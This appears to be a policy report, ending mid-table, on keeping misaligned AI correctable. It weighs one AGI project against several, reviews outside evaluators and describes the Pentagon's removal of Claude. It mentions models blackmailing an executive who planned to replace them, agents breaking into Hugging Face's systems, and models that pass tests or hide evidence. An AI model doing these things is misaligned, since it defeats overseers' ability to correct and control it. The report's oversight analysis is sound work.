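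Comparison with another company's model also shows whether a failure is avoidable. In the 2026 tests where models labelled another model's refusals, the Claude models had high error rates. Other developers' models made far fewer errors, which made it much less likely that the Claude models failed simply because the transcripts were hard to label. A country with one developer would lose most comparisons of this kind. It could still compare its models with free Chinese ones, which Schneier and Sanders put only a few months behind the leaders, but these might not yet have the abilities that cause the problem.

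A single project might also keep its best models to itself. Companies sell advanced models partly because a competitor will if they don't. Hadshar and Davidson expect less outside access without that pressure, so fewer customers and academics would use the most capable model and notice its faults. One advantage of secrecy is that criminals would also have less access.

Finally, a developer and a government can check each other only if they are reasonably independent. Hadshar and Davidson expect any AGI project to work closely with the US government, but a president has limited attention, and a single project could get all of it. An official who found a flaw would then be reporting a failure of the government's own programme. Lichtenberg quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, who wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun.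 Sacks was worried about surveillance and social control, but a fused company and government would also be bad at investigating themselves.

### When the project holds too much power

Some arguments for and against a single project assume that its AI will follow instructions. These arguments concern people misusing power, but the issues they raise also affect how well anyone could correct a misaligned AI.

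Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is a short note on what might happen if AI rapidly improved itself. The first project to build AGI would decide whom its AI obeys. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the project could automate most of the economy, build an army and stop others from developing a rival system. It would then be a world government in practice, and others would keep only the power it allowed them. The note treats this as one possible outcome, depending on how fast and how concentrated the improvement is.

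This would be dangerous if it happened at a private company, because corporate boards weren't designed to govern countries and the chief executive might outwit or ignore them. But a private company is also the least likely to get that far, because its government starts with far more physical power, can monitor the company and can take it over. A government-led project has no such authority above it, although other countries could make threats or withhold parts of the chip supply chain.

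Forethought therefore prefers a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The coalition would govern under an interim agreement that expires after some years, because people would design better permanent institutions with more time and AI's help. Countries outside it would receive large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to steal the weights, rush their own development or attack. The note presents these as weakly held conclusions about one scenario, not as an overall case for such a project.

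The scenario assumes that alignment is achievable. If the project's AI were misaligned, the AI would hold every advantage described in the note, and a coalition would help only if its members could discover the problem. Several governments with their own inspectors might find it sooner than one government would. But they would all be inspecting the same model, so the coalition would add independent overseers but no independent AI.

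Another critic of centralization compares a single AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner the power to rule everyone else. The critic argues that gaining so much power is wrong even with good intentions, because everyone else would live at the project's mercy. The power would also be likely to corrupt the project's owners. People mostly behave decently because they depend on others who can object, refuse to cooperate or leave, and a project with overwhelming power wouldn't have to listen to any of them.

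The critic calls this argument deliberately one-sided and accepts that several projects might find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Still, the point about corruption is relevant to misalignment. An ordinary company's managers have to respond when customers, regulators or competitors complain about its AI. If a dominant project's managers could ignore such complaints, a flaw could last much longer after someone noticed it. Having three "rings" would reduce this danger, though their owners might collude.

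### How firm is the conclusion?

Hadshar and Davidson are much more confident that the answer is unclear than that centralization is bad. They call their analysis a rough research note and warn that no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good. Their conclusion could change if only one project could keep its model weights secure, if regulation failed to slow the domestic race, or if China didn't speed up in response.

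It also depends on how they weigh different dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate, and they treat dictatorship as a major way to lose a good future. One commenter objected that the concentration of power among humans matters only if humans stay in control of the AI. Someone who thinks misalignment is far more likely might accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return for fewer training runs and better security. But that person would also have more reason to want someone outside the project who could discover that its AI was misaligned, so a higher estimate doesn't settle whether one project is safer.

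Hadshar and Davidson think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than whether there is one project or several. A single project might do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. This would keep some independent companies, but all their products would have the same underlying weights. Alternatively, several projects might each need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This looks better for catching misalignment because the models would still be trained separately, provided that the companies can keep their weights from being stolen.

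## Can a single project build independent checks inside itself?

A single project can build some independent internal checks, such as rival teams that train different models and review each other's work. But the teams would still share the project's leaders, budget and instructions. Hadshar and Davidson objected to a single project partly because few people outside it would have the expertise to expose its mistakes. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and in 1952 it set up a second laboratory to compete with the first.

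### The second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, much sooner than Western experts had expected, and less than a year later North Korea invaded South Korea. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022), the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller argued that the United States needed a second laboratory to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. The new laboratory opened in Livermore, California, on 2 September 1952.

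The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) gives another reason besides speed for a second laboratory, which is that it would reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots. Livermore's charter was to pursue designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos, much as Littlewood and Miller later recommended for software teams. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 its designs were beginning to work.

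For most of the Cold War, each laboratory reviewed its own designs and then tested them. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and a test showed clearly whether the designers were right. The laboratories reviewed each other's work only occasionally and informally, mostly after a test had failed. They shared the results of failed tests with each other and with Sandia, a third laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, so that all three could look for the flaw.

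In the best-known case of one laboratory catching the other's mistake, Los Alamos showed that an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion wasn't feasible, after Livermore had developed the idea and run preliminary tests. This shows what a second expert team can do, but it is only one case. Most of the benefits that the National Academies attribute to the rivalry are better weapons, such as smaller warheads and less sensitive explosives. The evidence also comes largely from laboratory experts and the committee's own experience, so it may somewhat overstate the system's benefits.

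The two laboratories both belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the University of California managed both, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory* (1998). *Warhead politics*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes their missions as essentially identical. Sandia opened a branch beside Livermore to design different non-nuclear systems, but the branch relied on teams in New Mexico for many components, including radars and neutron generators. A flaw in one of these components, or a mistake in the government's requirements, could have affected both laboratories' weapons.

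The precedent is weaker for AI because a second team's AI could fail by doing harm. Livermore's early failures added little danger, since a bomb design that fails usually just wastes a test. Livermore also helped the country build more powerful weapons sooner, and a second AI team could likewise speed up the technology it was meant to make safer.

Reviewers in an AI project would also have a harder job than Cold War weapons designers, who could settle disagreements with a nuclear test. A misaligned model may recognize a test and pass it, so AI is closer to the period since 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear tests. US weapons laboratories have since had to depend more on each other's judgement, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine.

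### One base model, many companies

Under one proposal, only a single "Pre-Training Project" would be allowed to increase the computing power used for pre-training. Its only other work would be to test for catastrophic risks and do the post-training needed for those tests and for its own AI research agents. More than five private companies would then fine-tune its models, connect them to other software, sell access and check that they were safe for particular uses.

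The main purpose is to limit the project's power. It couldn't charge monopoly prices, favour its own products or spend large profits on lobbying, and no domestic competitor would be racing it. Whether anyone could hold such a project to these limits is an open question.

The obvious common cause is the base model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that pre-training gives it a flaw that misaligns every product built on it, and each company's own changes add an independent 5% chance of misaligning its product. The table compares this case with one where five companies each train their own base model, with the same chances of error.

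| Arrangement | All products misaligned | At least one misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Five companies, shared base model | Just over 5% | 26.5% |
| Five companies, separate base models | About 0.001% | 40.1% |

The chance that all the products are misaligned never falls below 5%, however many companies join, but the shared base reduces the chance that at least one is misaligned, as correlation did in the earlier calculations. These figures assume that a flaw in the base model is permanent. Post-training might remove some flaws, although in the experiment by Tice and colleagues it only weakened the effects of bad examples in the pre-training text. Hidden traits also pass more easily between products that share a base model if companies train on each other's outputs.

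The companies would still be useful inspectors. Each would study the model for its own customers, and one might notice a flaw the project had missed. But none would have recent experience of pre-training a frontier model, and only the project could train a replacement. The companies might also never see the project's internal research agents, which would be post-trained separately and would probably help build the next base model.

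### An international project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a different kind of check, in which several governments share control. Its model is Intelsat, the international organization set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved them.

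The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The other founders would have 15% of the votes between them. If they all sided with the United States, the total would be 67%, just above the threshold. The United States would therefore need substantial support to deploy a model, though it could block any major decision.

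Stopping a training run isn't on Forethought's list of major decisions, so the American majority could normally decide to continue. The design has two physical checks that don't depend on a vote:

- The data centres would have kill switches, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to them. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept this. In a milder version, each country would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.
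- Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights. Forethought suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which rebuilds a file only when a set number of holders combine their parts.

A kill switch could help contain a misaligned model if someone noticed the problem in time and the model hadn't already copied itself elsewhere. Splitting the weights mainly prevents theft or seizure by one country. It would do little against a misaligned model in use, because a data centre needs the complete weights to run it.

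The draft treaty lets the project hire "one or more companies", and the number of companies matters more for misalignment than the number of governments. With one company, nine governments would be overseeing one base model. The project could compare two models if it hired two companies that pre-trained separately, but both models would have to follow the same constraints on how the AI should behave, so a mistake in those constraints would affect both.

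The Forethought author has since become more hesitant about the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment. If they are, there would be less reason to replace independent companies with a monopoly.

### Separate teams inside one project

The closest AI equivalent of Livermore would be a second team within the project that pre-trains its own model. The two teams could use different data, training methods and safety tests, and examine each other's models. This would remove the shared base model, which the pre-training proposal keeps by design. Los Alamos itself pursued two bomb designs in parallel during the Second World War.

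Other common causes of failure would remain. The teams would probably train on much of the same public text, use the same chips and report to the same director. They would also need to share enough information to review each other's work without copying each other's methods. If one team fell behind and restarted from the other's weights, both would be building on the same base model.

A cheaper alternative is a separate team that only reviews. In the 1980s, Sandia set up a full-time group to assess the safety and reliability of its weapon components. The group reported directly to the laboratory's director and deputy director, so the designers couldn't suppress its findings. An AI project could copy this arrangement, but it wouldn't protect against a director who had promised the president a result and didn't want to hear about a flaw.

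The second team wouldn't have to release its model. It could keep the model as a comparison, to show whether a failure in the first team's model was avoidable. This would add less risk than using both models in government, but an unreleased model can still do harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

### The outside checks of late 2026

A project could also bring in outsiders. Developers have started to do this with embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, the non-profit that had investigated OpenAI's agents, had begun such work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level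 access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

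On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

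OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors employee-level access. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complain that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. The restriction on conversations seems the more serious problem, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June but its leaders hadn't understood them.

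The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, covers more developers. Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that these commitments are voluntary. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

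In early December, the companies had promised much of this but not yet done it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and would aim to hold the first board committee review by 31 January 2027.

| Check | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss it? |
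|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR raises its own money | Anthropic, presumably by ending access |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI, presumably by ending access |
| The Accord's outside auditor | The company | Presumably the company, which hires it | Presumably the company |
| The Accord's board committee | The company's board | The company | Presumably the board or shareholders |

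Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR seems fairly secure financially, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It also works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could continue if one of them ended the arrangement.

An auditor of a single national project would have less freedom, because losing that client would mean losing all access to frontier models. A legislature could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the auditor, provided the project's managers couldn't dismiss it. Several states have begun to regulate audits. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Companies also can't dismiss a state attorney general the way they can end an evaluator's access. California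 sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control".

### When extra safeguards backfire

Adding reviewers doesn't always make a system safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, as the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear facilities, Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could lead to shared errors, shirking and overconfidence. All three could also arise in an AI project.

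Every evaluator with access to the company's systems is another person a thief could bribe or hack. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators might also assume that the board committee is following up on their findings, while the committee assumes that the evaluators have found everything important.

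Overconfidence may be the most immediate danger. Reuters reports that AI companies promote outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. After signing the Accord, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the Accord's controls and audits "should give people more confidence" in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. More than two months later, the companies were still agreeing on a deadline for hiring the auditors.

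In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn accepts that extra guards can cause problems and cites some evidence of this from interviews at US nuclear plants. But he replies that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. They don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding guards, as Sagan acknowledges. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supports Sagan's concern about common errors, but it was too simple to show how large the effect would be in a real organization.

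A rough calculation supports Bunn. Suppose one review team catches 80% of serious flaws, and adding a second makes both teams less careful. If they miss flaws independently, each team's rate could fall a long way, to about 55%, before the pair did worse than the original team alone. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, each team's rate could fall only to about 69%. A project that adds a second review team should therefore avoid giving both teams the same AI model to help them look for flaws.

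## Can an institution stop using a model it depends on?

An institution can usually stop using a model it depends on, but replacing the model can take months. In 2026 the US Department of Defense took more than seven months to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems. If Claude had been misaligned, that would have been a long time to leave it in place.

### Why separate buyers choose the same model

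Buyers often end up with the same model because it is the best available. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a model can leave all of them worse off even if it never breaks down. In the paper's main example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

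Suppose there are two equally strong candidates and one weak one. A private evaluator ranks the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, ranking the weak candidate first 10% of the time, second 44% and last 46%. Each strong candidate ranks above the other half the time.

If both firms use private evaluators, the firm that hires first takes the weak candidate 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second firm must choose between the weak candidate and the remaining strong one. Its evaluator ranks the weak candidate higher 40% of the time. This happens in the 20% of cases where it ranks the weak candidate first, and in half of the 40% where it ranks the weak candidate second, because half the time the first firm has already hired the strong candidate ranked above. The second firm therefore takes the weak candidate in 0.8 × 0.4,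 or 32%, of all cases, so one of the two firms makes the bad hire 52% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, and the weak one is among them 54% of the time. The firm that hires second no longer gets an independent ranking of the candidates. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Other firm uses a private evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
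|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a private evaluator | 26% | 28% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 17.8% | 27% |

This firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both firms use it, each makes the bad hire 27% of the time instead of 26%.

The loss in this example is small, and so are the losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated. In one case with three candidates, the firms lost about 4% of the value of their hires. In another with three firms, each got a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing a ranking makes no difference or helps slightly.

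A later result limits how bad the loss can get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that firms choosing selfishly still hire candidates worth at least half as much as under the best combination of ranking methods. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof asks what happens to the candidates that firms would hire under the best combination:

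- If other firms have already hired at least half of that value when each firm's turn comes, the selfish outcome contains at least half the value too.
- If not, more than half is still available, and firms could get it by switching methods. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be doing at least that well.

The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each method is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the methods are systematically biased, the guarantee weakens and the loss can be unlimited. A misaligned model could well be biased in this way, so the result is less reassuring for misalignment than for ordinary mistakes.

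Ministries don't usually compete for the same candidates, so this loss may not affect them. But they have a similar incentive, because each gets better results from the best model and none suffers all the harm if the whole government has no alternative.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. Staff used it to search large datasets, write software and help plan operations. Palantir had built it into Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that in late February xAI became the second company approved for classified use. But CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that in March Anthropic was still the only company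 with models running on classified systems, so xAI's approval alone hadn't given the Pentagon a working substitute.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials argued that law and policy already barred those uses, and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses a tool it has bought. Anthropic considered both uses unsafe, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called them contrary to American values.

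On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to comply and declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The formal designation followed in early March. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the war.

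### Seven months to remove it

In a memo of 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. About ten days later, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

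Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that by 10 September an estimated 90% of the work had moved to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and more than five weeks past his deadline.

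It is hard to be sure when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in late September or early October for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Both accounts could be true if the remaining uses were outside Maven. On 20 November, Michael again made a narrower claim than the Pentagon's statement. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it wasn't for "war activities" or the other tasks Anthropic refused to support, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

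Even so, the removal was faster than some people expected. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, had estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon had the authority to speed up its own approvals, and it hired several other suppliers, but a small ministry might not be able to do either.

### What the users said

Many users didn't want to give Claude up. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, quotes a contractor who called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said staff were sometimes using Microsoft Excel for work that Claude had done. Developers would also lose the agents they had built to sort through large amounts of data. Another senior official said that losing Anthropic's coding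 tool had frustrated developers, but that they shouldn't rely on a single tool.

Some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay too, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement. People would probably resist giving up a misaligned model for the same ordinary reasons if it was good at its job.

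Six months later, Michael gave a more favourable account, saying Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had an interest in saying so, but the models had also improved since March. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That comparison is partly unfair to the new models because the official's unclassified government platform didn't let people build agents or connect AI to their email.

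Michael also said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the model might fall behind its competitors. The same lack of alternatives would have been a problem if the model had turned out to be misaligned.

### The functions with no substitute

Davies allowed exemptions only for critical national security work with no viable alternative, and units requesting one had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. This rule is sensible for a contract dispute, but if a model were misaligned, the exemptions could leave it in the functions where it could do the most harm. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* (2026) reports that Davies wanted to prioritize removing Claude from systems connected with nuclear weapons and missile defence. That would reduce the danger if the units using those systems had substitutes for Claude.

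Contractors had to certify that they no longer used Anthropic's products in defence work. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said most suppliers would find this very hard to do for their whole supply chain. But within about a week of the ban, ten small defence start-ups backed by one investor had cut back their use of Claude for defence work and were looking for replacements, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

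When an institution removes a model, the work the model has done remains. Many of Maven's prompts and workflows came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir expected to rebuild parts of its software. If a misaligned model had written code with hidden weaknesses, another system might exploit them after the model was removed, much as OpenAI's agents in July used material that earlier agents had left behind.

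### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

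On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national security work. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law applied to its conduct regardless of motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore continue to exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling didn't bar the rest of the government from using it.

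On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

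The dispute was partly about how far a customer can trust a model it doesn't fully understand. The government argued that Anthropic could keep secret access to Claude after installation. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin found the company had no such access in national security systems, and that Claude was "no riskier" than any other "black box" model. If she is right, replacing Claude with another company's model would mainly swap one set of possible hidden flaws for another. Her finding about access also suggests that if Anthropic had discovered a dangerous flaw, it could have warned the Pentagon but couldn't have switched off the classified copies itself.

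### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The public version of Fable 5 was much easier to switch off, because Anthropic controlled access to it. The company released the model on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day to make sure it complied.

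*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the order came after Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to obtain information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern.

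The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the problem Amazon found. Customers began to get Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Some cybersecurity questions now went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks than before. An institution that went straight back to Fable 5 would have been using a system that behaved differently from the one it had tested.

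Little public information exists about what individual organizations did during the suspension. Delante's *US government suspends access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that subscribers went back to Opus 4.8 and that developers who had built on the suspended models faced severe disruption. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people using AI. On 22 June, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Remains Suspended* (2026) told businesses to plan for the model to stay unavailable. The damage was probably limited, because few organizations could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been public.

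Opus 4.8 was a convenient substitute because Anthropic's other models stayed available. It would have been a weaker defence against misalignment, since it came from the same developer. An order against the whole company would have made Opus 4.8 unavailable too.

### If the model were misaligned

Both removals came from legal or political decisions about models that were working, so nobody first had to discover an unintended goal in Claude. Officials announced the Pentagon's decision publicly and gave staff months to carry it out.

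Before an institution removed a misaligned model, someone would have to find the problem and convince the people in charge. The 2026 disputes suggest how hard this could be. Two courts reached different conclusions about Anthropic within a month, and the company and the government disagreed about whether Fable 5's flaw was serious. A misaligned model might also hide evidence of the problem or give its users reasons to doubt that evidence. But clear evidence of danger could speed up removal, because users would have less reason to wait for a settlement.

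Advance notice could be harmful too. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, several models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. If a ministry announced a six-month transition and used the outgoing model to move records or write software for its successor, the model would have the time and access to interfere. It might be safer to cut off the model's most dangerous permissions on the first day and transfer its other work more slowly.

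The risk depends heavily on how long removal takes. Suppose a misaligned model has a 1% chance each week of causing serious harm. The total chance of serious harm would be about 27% over the 31 weeks that the Pentagon took to remove Claude, but about 4% if removal took four weeks.

### What makes switching possible

An institution can prepare most of what it needs before anything goes wrong:

- A substitute with the necessary approvals that has already done some of the real work. It should come from a different developer and, if possible, a different base model. The institution also needs to retest it after updates.
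- Data, instructions and workflows in a form that another model can use. Keeping the records isn't enough if the knowledge of how to process them exists only in prompts and agents built for one model.
- Staff who can still do the work. Using Excel was slower, but the Pentagon could do it because some people still knew how to search the data themselves.
- A list of everywhere the model is in use, including contractors' products and the software it has written. The Pentagon ordered contractors to report their reliance on Anthropic only after the dispute had started.
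- The authority and technical means to cut off the model without the supplier's help.

Staff skills may be the easiest of these to lose. One official told Vincent that team members had to run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The aim was to make them learn to use AI, which is reasonable, but a team that always works this way may forget how to work without it. Occasionally spending a day doing essential work with the substitute, or without AI, would keep people in practice and show which functions had no working backup.

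## Would separating military, financial and administrative AI limit the damage?

Separating military, financial and administrative AI would probably limit how far damage from a misaligned system spreads, but it would do little to prevent damage within each function. It would also make smaller failures more frequent, because a government would have more systems that could go wrong. The case for separation depends on how much worse it is to lose control of several functions at once than of one.

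### Force, money and records

Armies can compel people, treasuries can pay them, and official records establish who owns what and who approved an order. An AI system confined to one of these functions lacks the powers of the other two. A misaligned military system might order equipment it couldn't pay for and leave traces in files it couldn't edit. A system that worked in all three functions could order the equipment, pay for it and falsely record that a minister had approved it.

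Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and, if there are three, they fail independently.

| Functions with a misaligned AI | One model for all three | Three independent models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72.9% |
| One | 0% | 24.3% |
| Two | 0% | 2.7% |
| Three | 10% | 0.1% |

The average number of functions with a misaligned AI is 0.3 whether one model runs all three functions or each has its own. Separation makes failures more frequent but usually smaller. If harm grows with the square of the number of functions affected (1 for one function, 4 for two, 9 for three), the expected harm is 0.9 with one model and 0.36 with three. But if losing any single function causes the full harm of 9, the expected harm is about 2.4 with three models and still 0.9 with one.

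The second assumption is most plausible for the military, because an AI that controls weapons may not need the treasury's help to cause a disaster. The functions also overlap. An army has its own budget and records, and a treasury can pay people to use force.

Separation limits the access each system is given, but a misaligned system could still break into the others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Still, breaking into another ministry takes longer than using existing access, and it gives people there a chance to notice.

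### Separation of powers and separation of duties

The US Constitution makes the president commander of the armed forces but leaves spending to Congress, which can fund the army for no more than two years at a time. James Madison argued in *The Federalist* that the branches would restrain each other because politicians would defend the powers of their own offices. This argument doesn't apply to AI models. A model in the treasury has no career there to protect, and its training may have given it the same tendencies as the army's model.

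Dividing AI by function also differs from dividing power between branches of government. The US military, the Treasury and most administrative agencies belong to the executive branch and answer to the president. Giving each a different model wouldn't give Congress or the courts any new power over them.

Accountants separate duties within an organization. One employee approves a payment, another sends the money and a third records it, so a thief needs an accomplice. This works because the employees are different people who fear getting caught and could report each other. Three instances of one model could do the three jobs, but all three would share any flaw in its weights.

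The accounting rule also divides the steps of a single transaction, which separating AI by function does not do. A misaligned treasury model could still approve, send and record a fraudulent payment without help from the army's model. The comparison therefore supports dividing work inside the treasury more than it supports keeping the treasury's AI apart from the army's.

### What a government can separate

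Two ministries can use different models but still share a password system, a data centre or an official who can overrule both. The table lists seven things a government can separate.

| What to separate | What this can keep from spreading | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A flaw in one set of weights | Flaws from shared training data or methods |
| Developer | One company's training mistakes, or its decision to withdraw service | Flaws common to the whole industry |
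| Credentials (the keys and permissions that give access) | A theft, or an agent's misuse of its access | Misuse within the function |
| Data | False or malicious records | A flaw already in the weights |
| Computing infrastructure | An outage or break-in at one data centre | A flaw that moves with the model |
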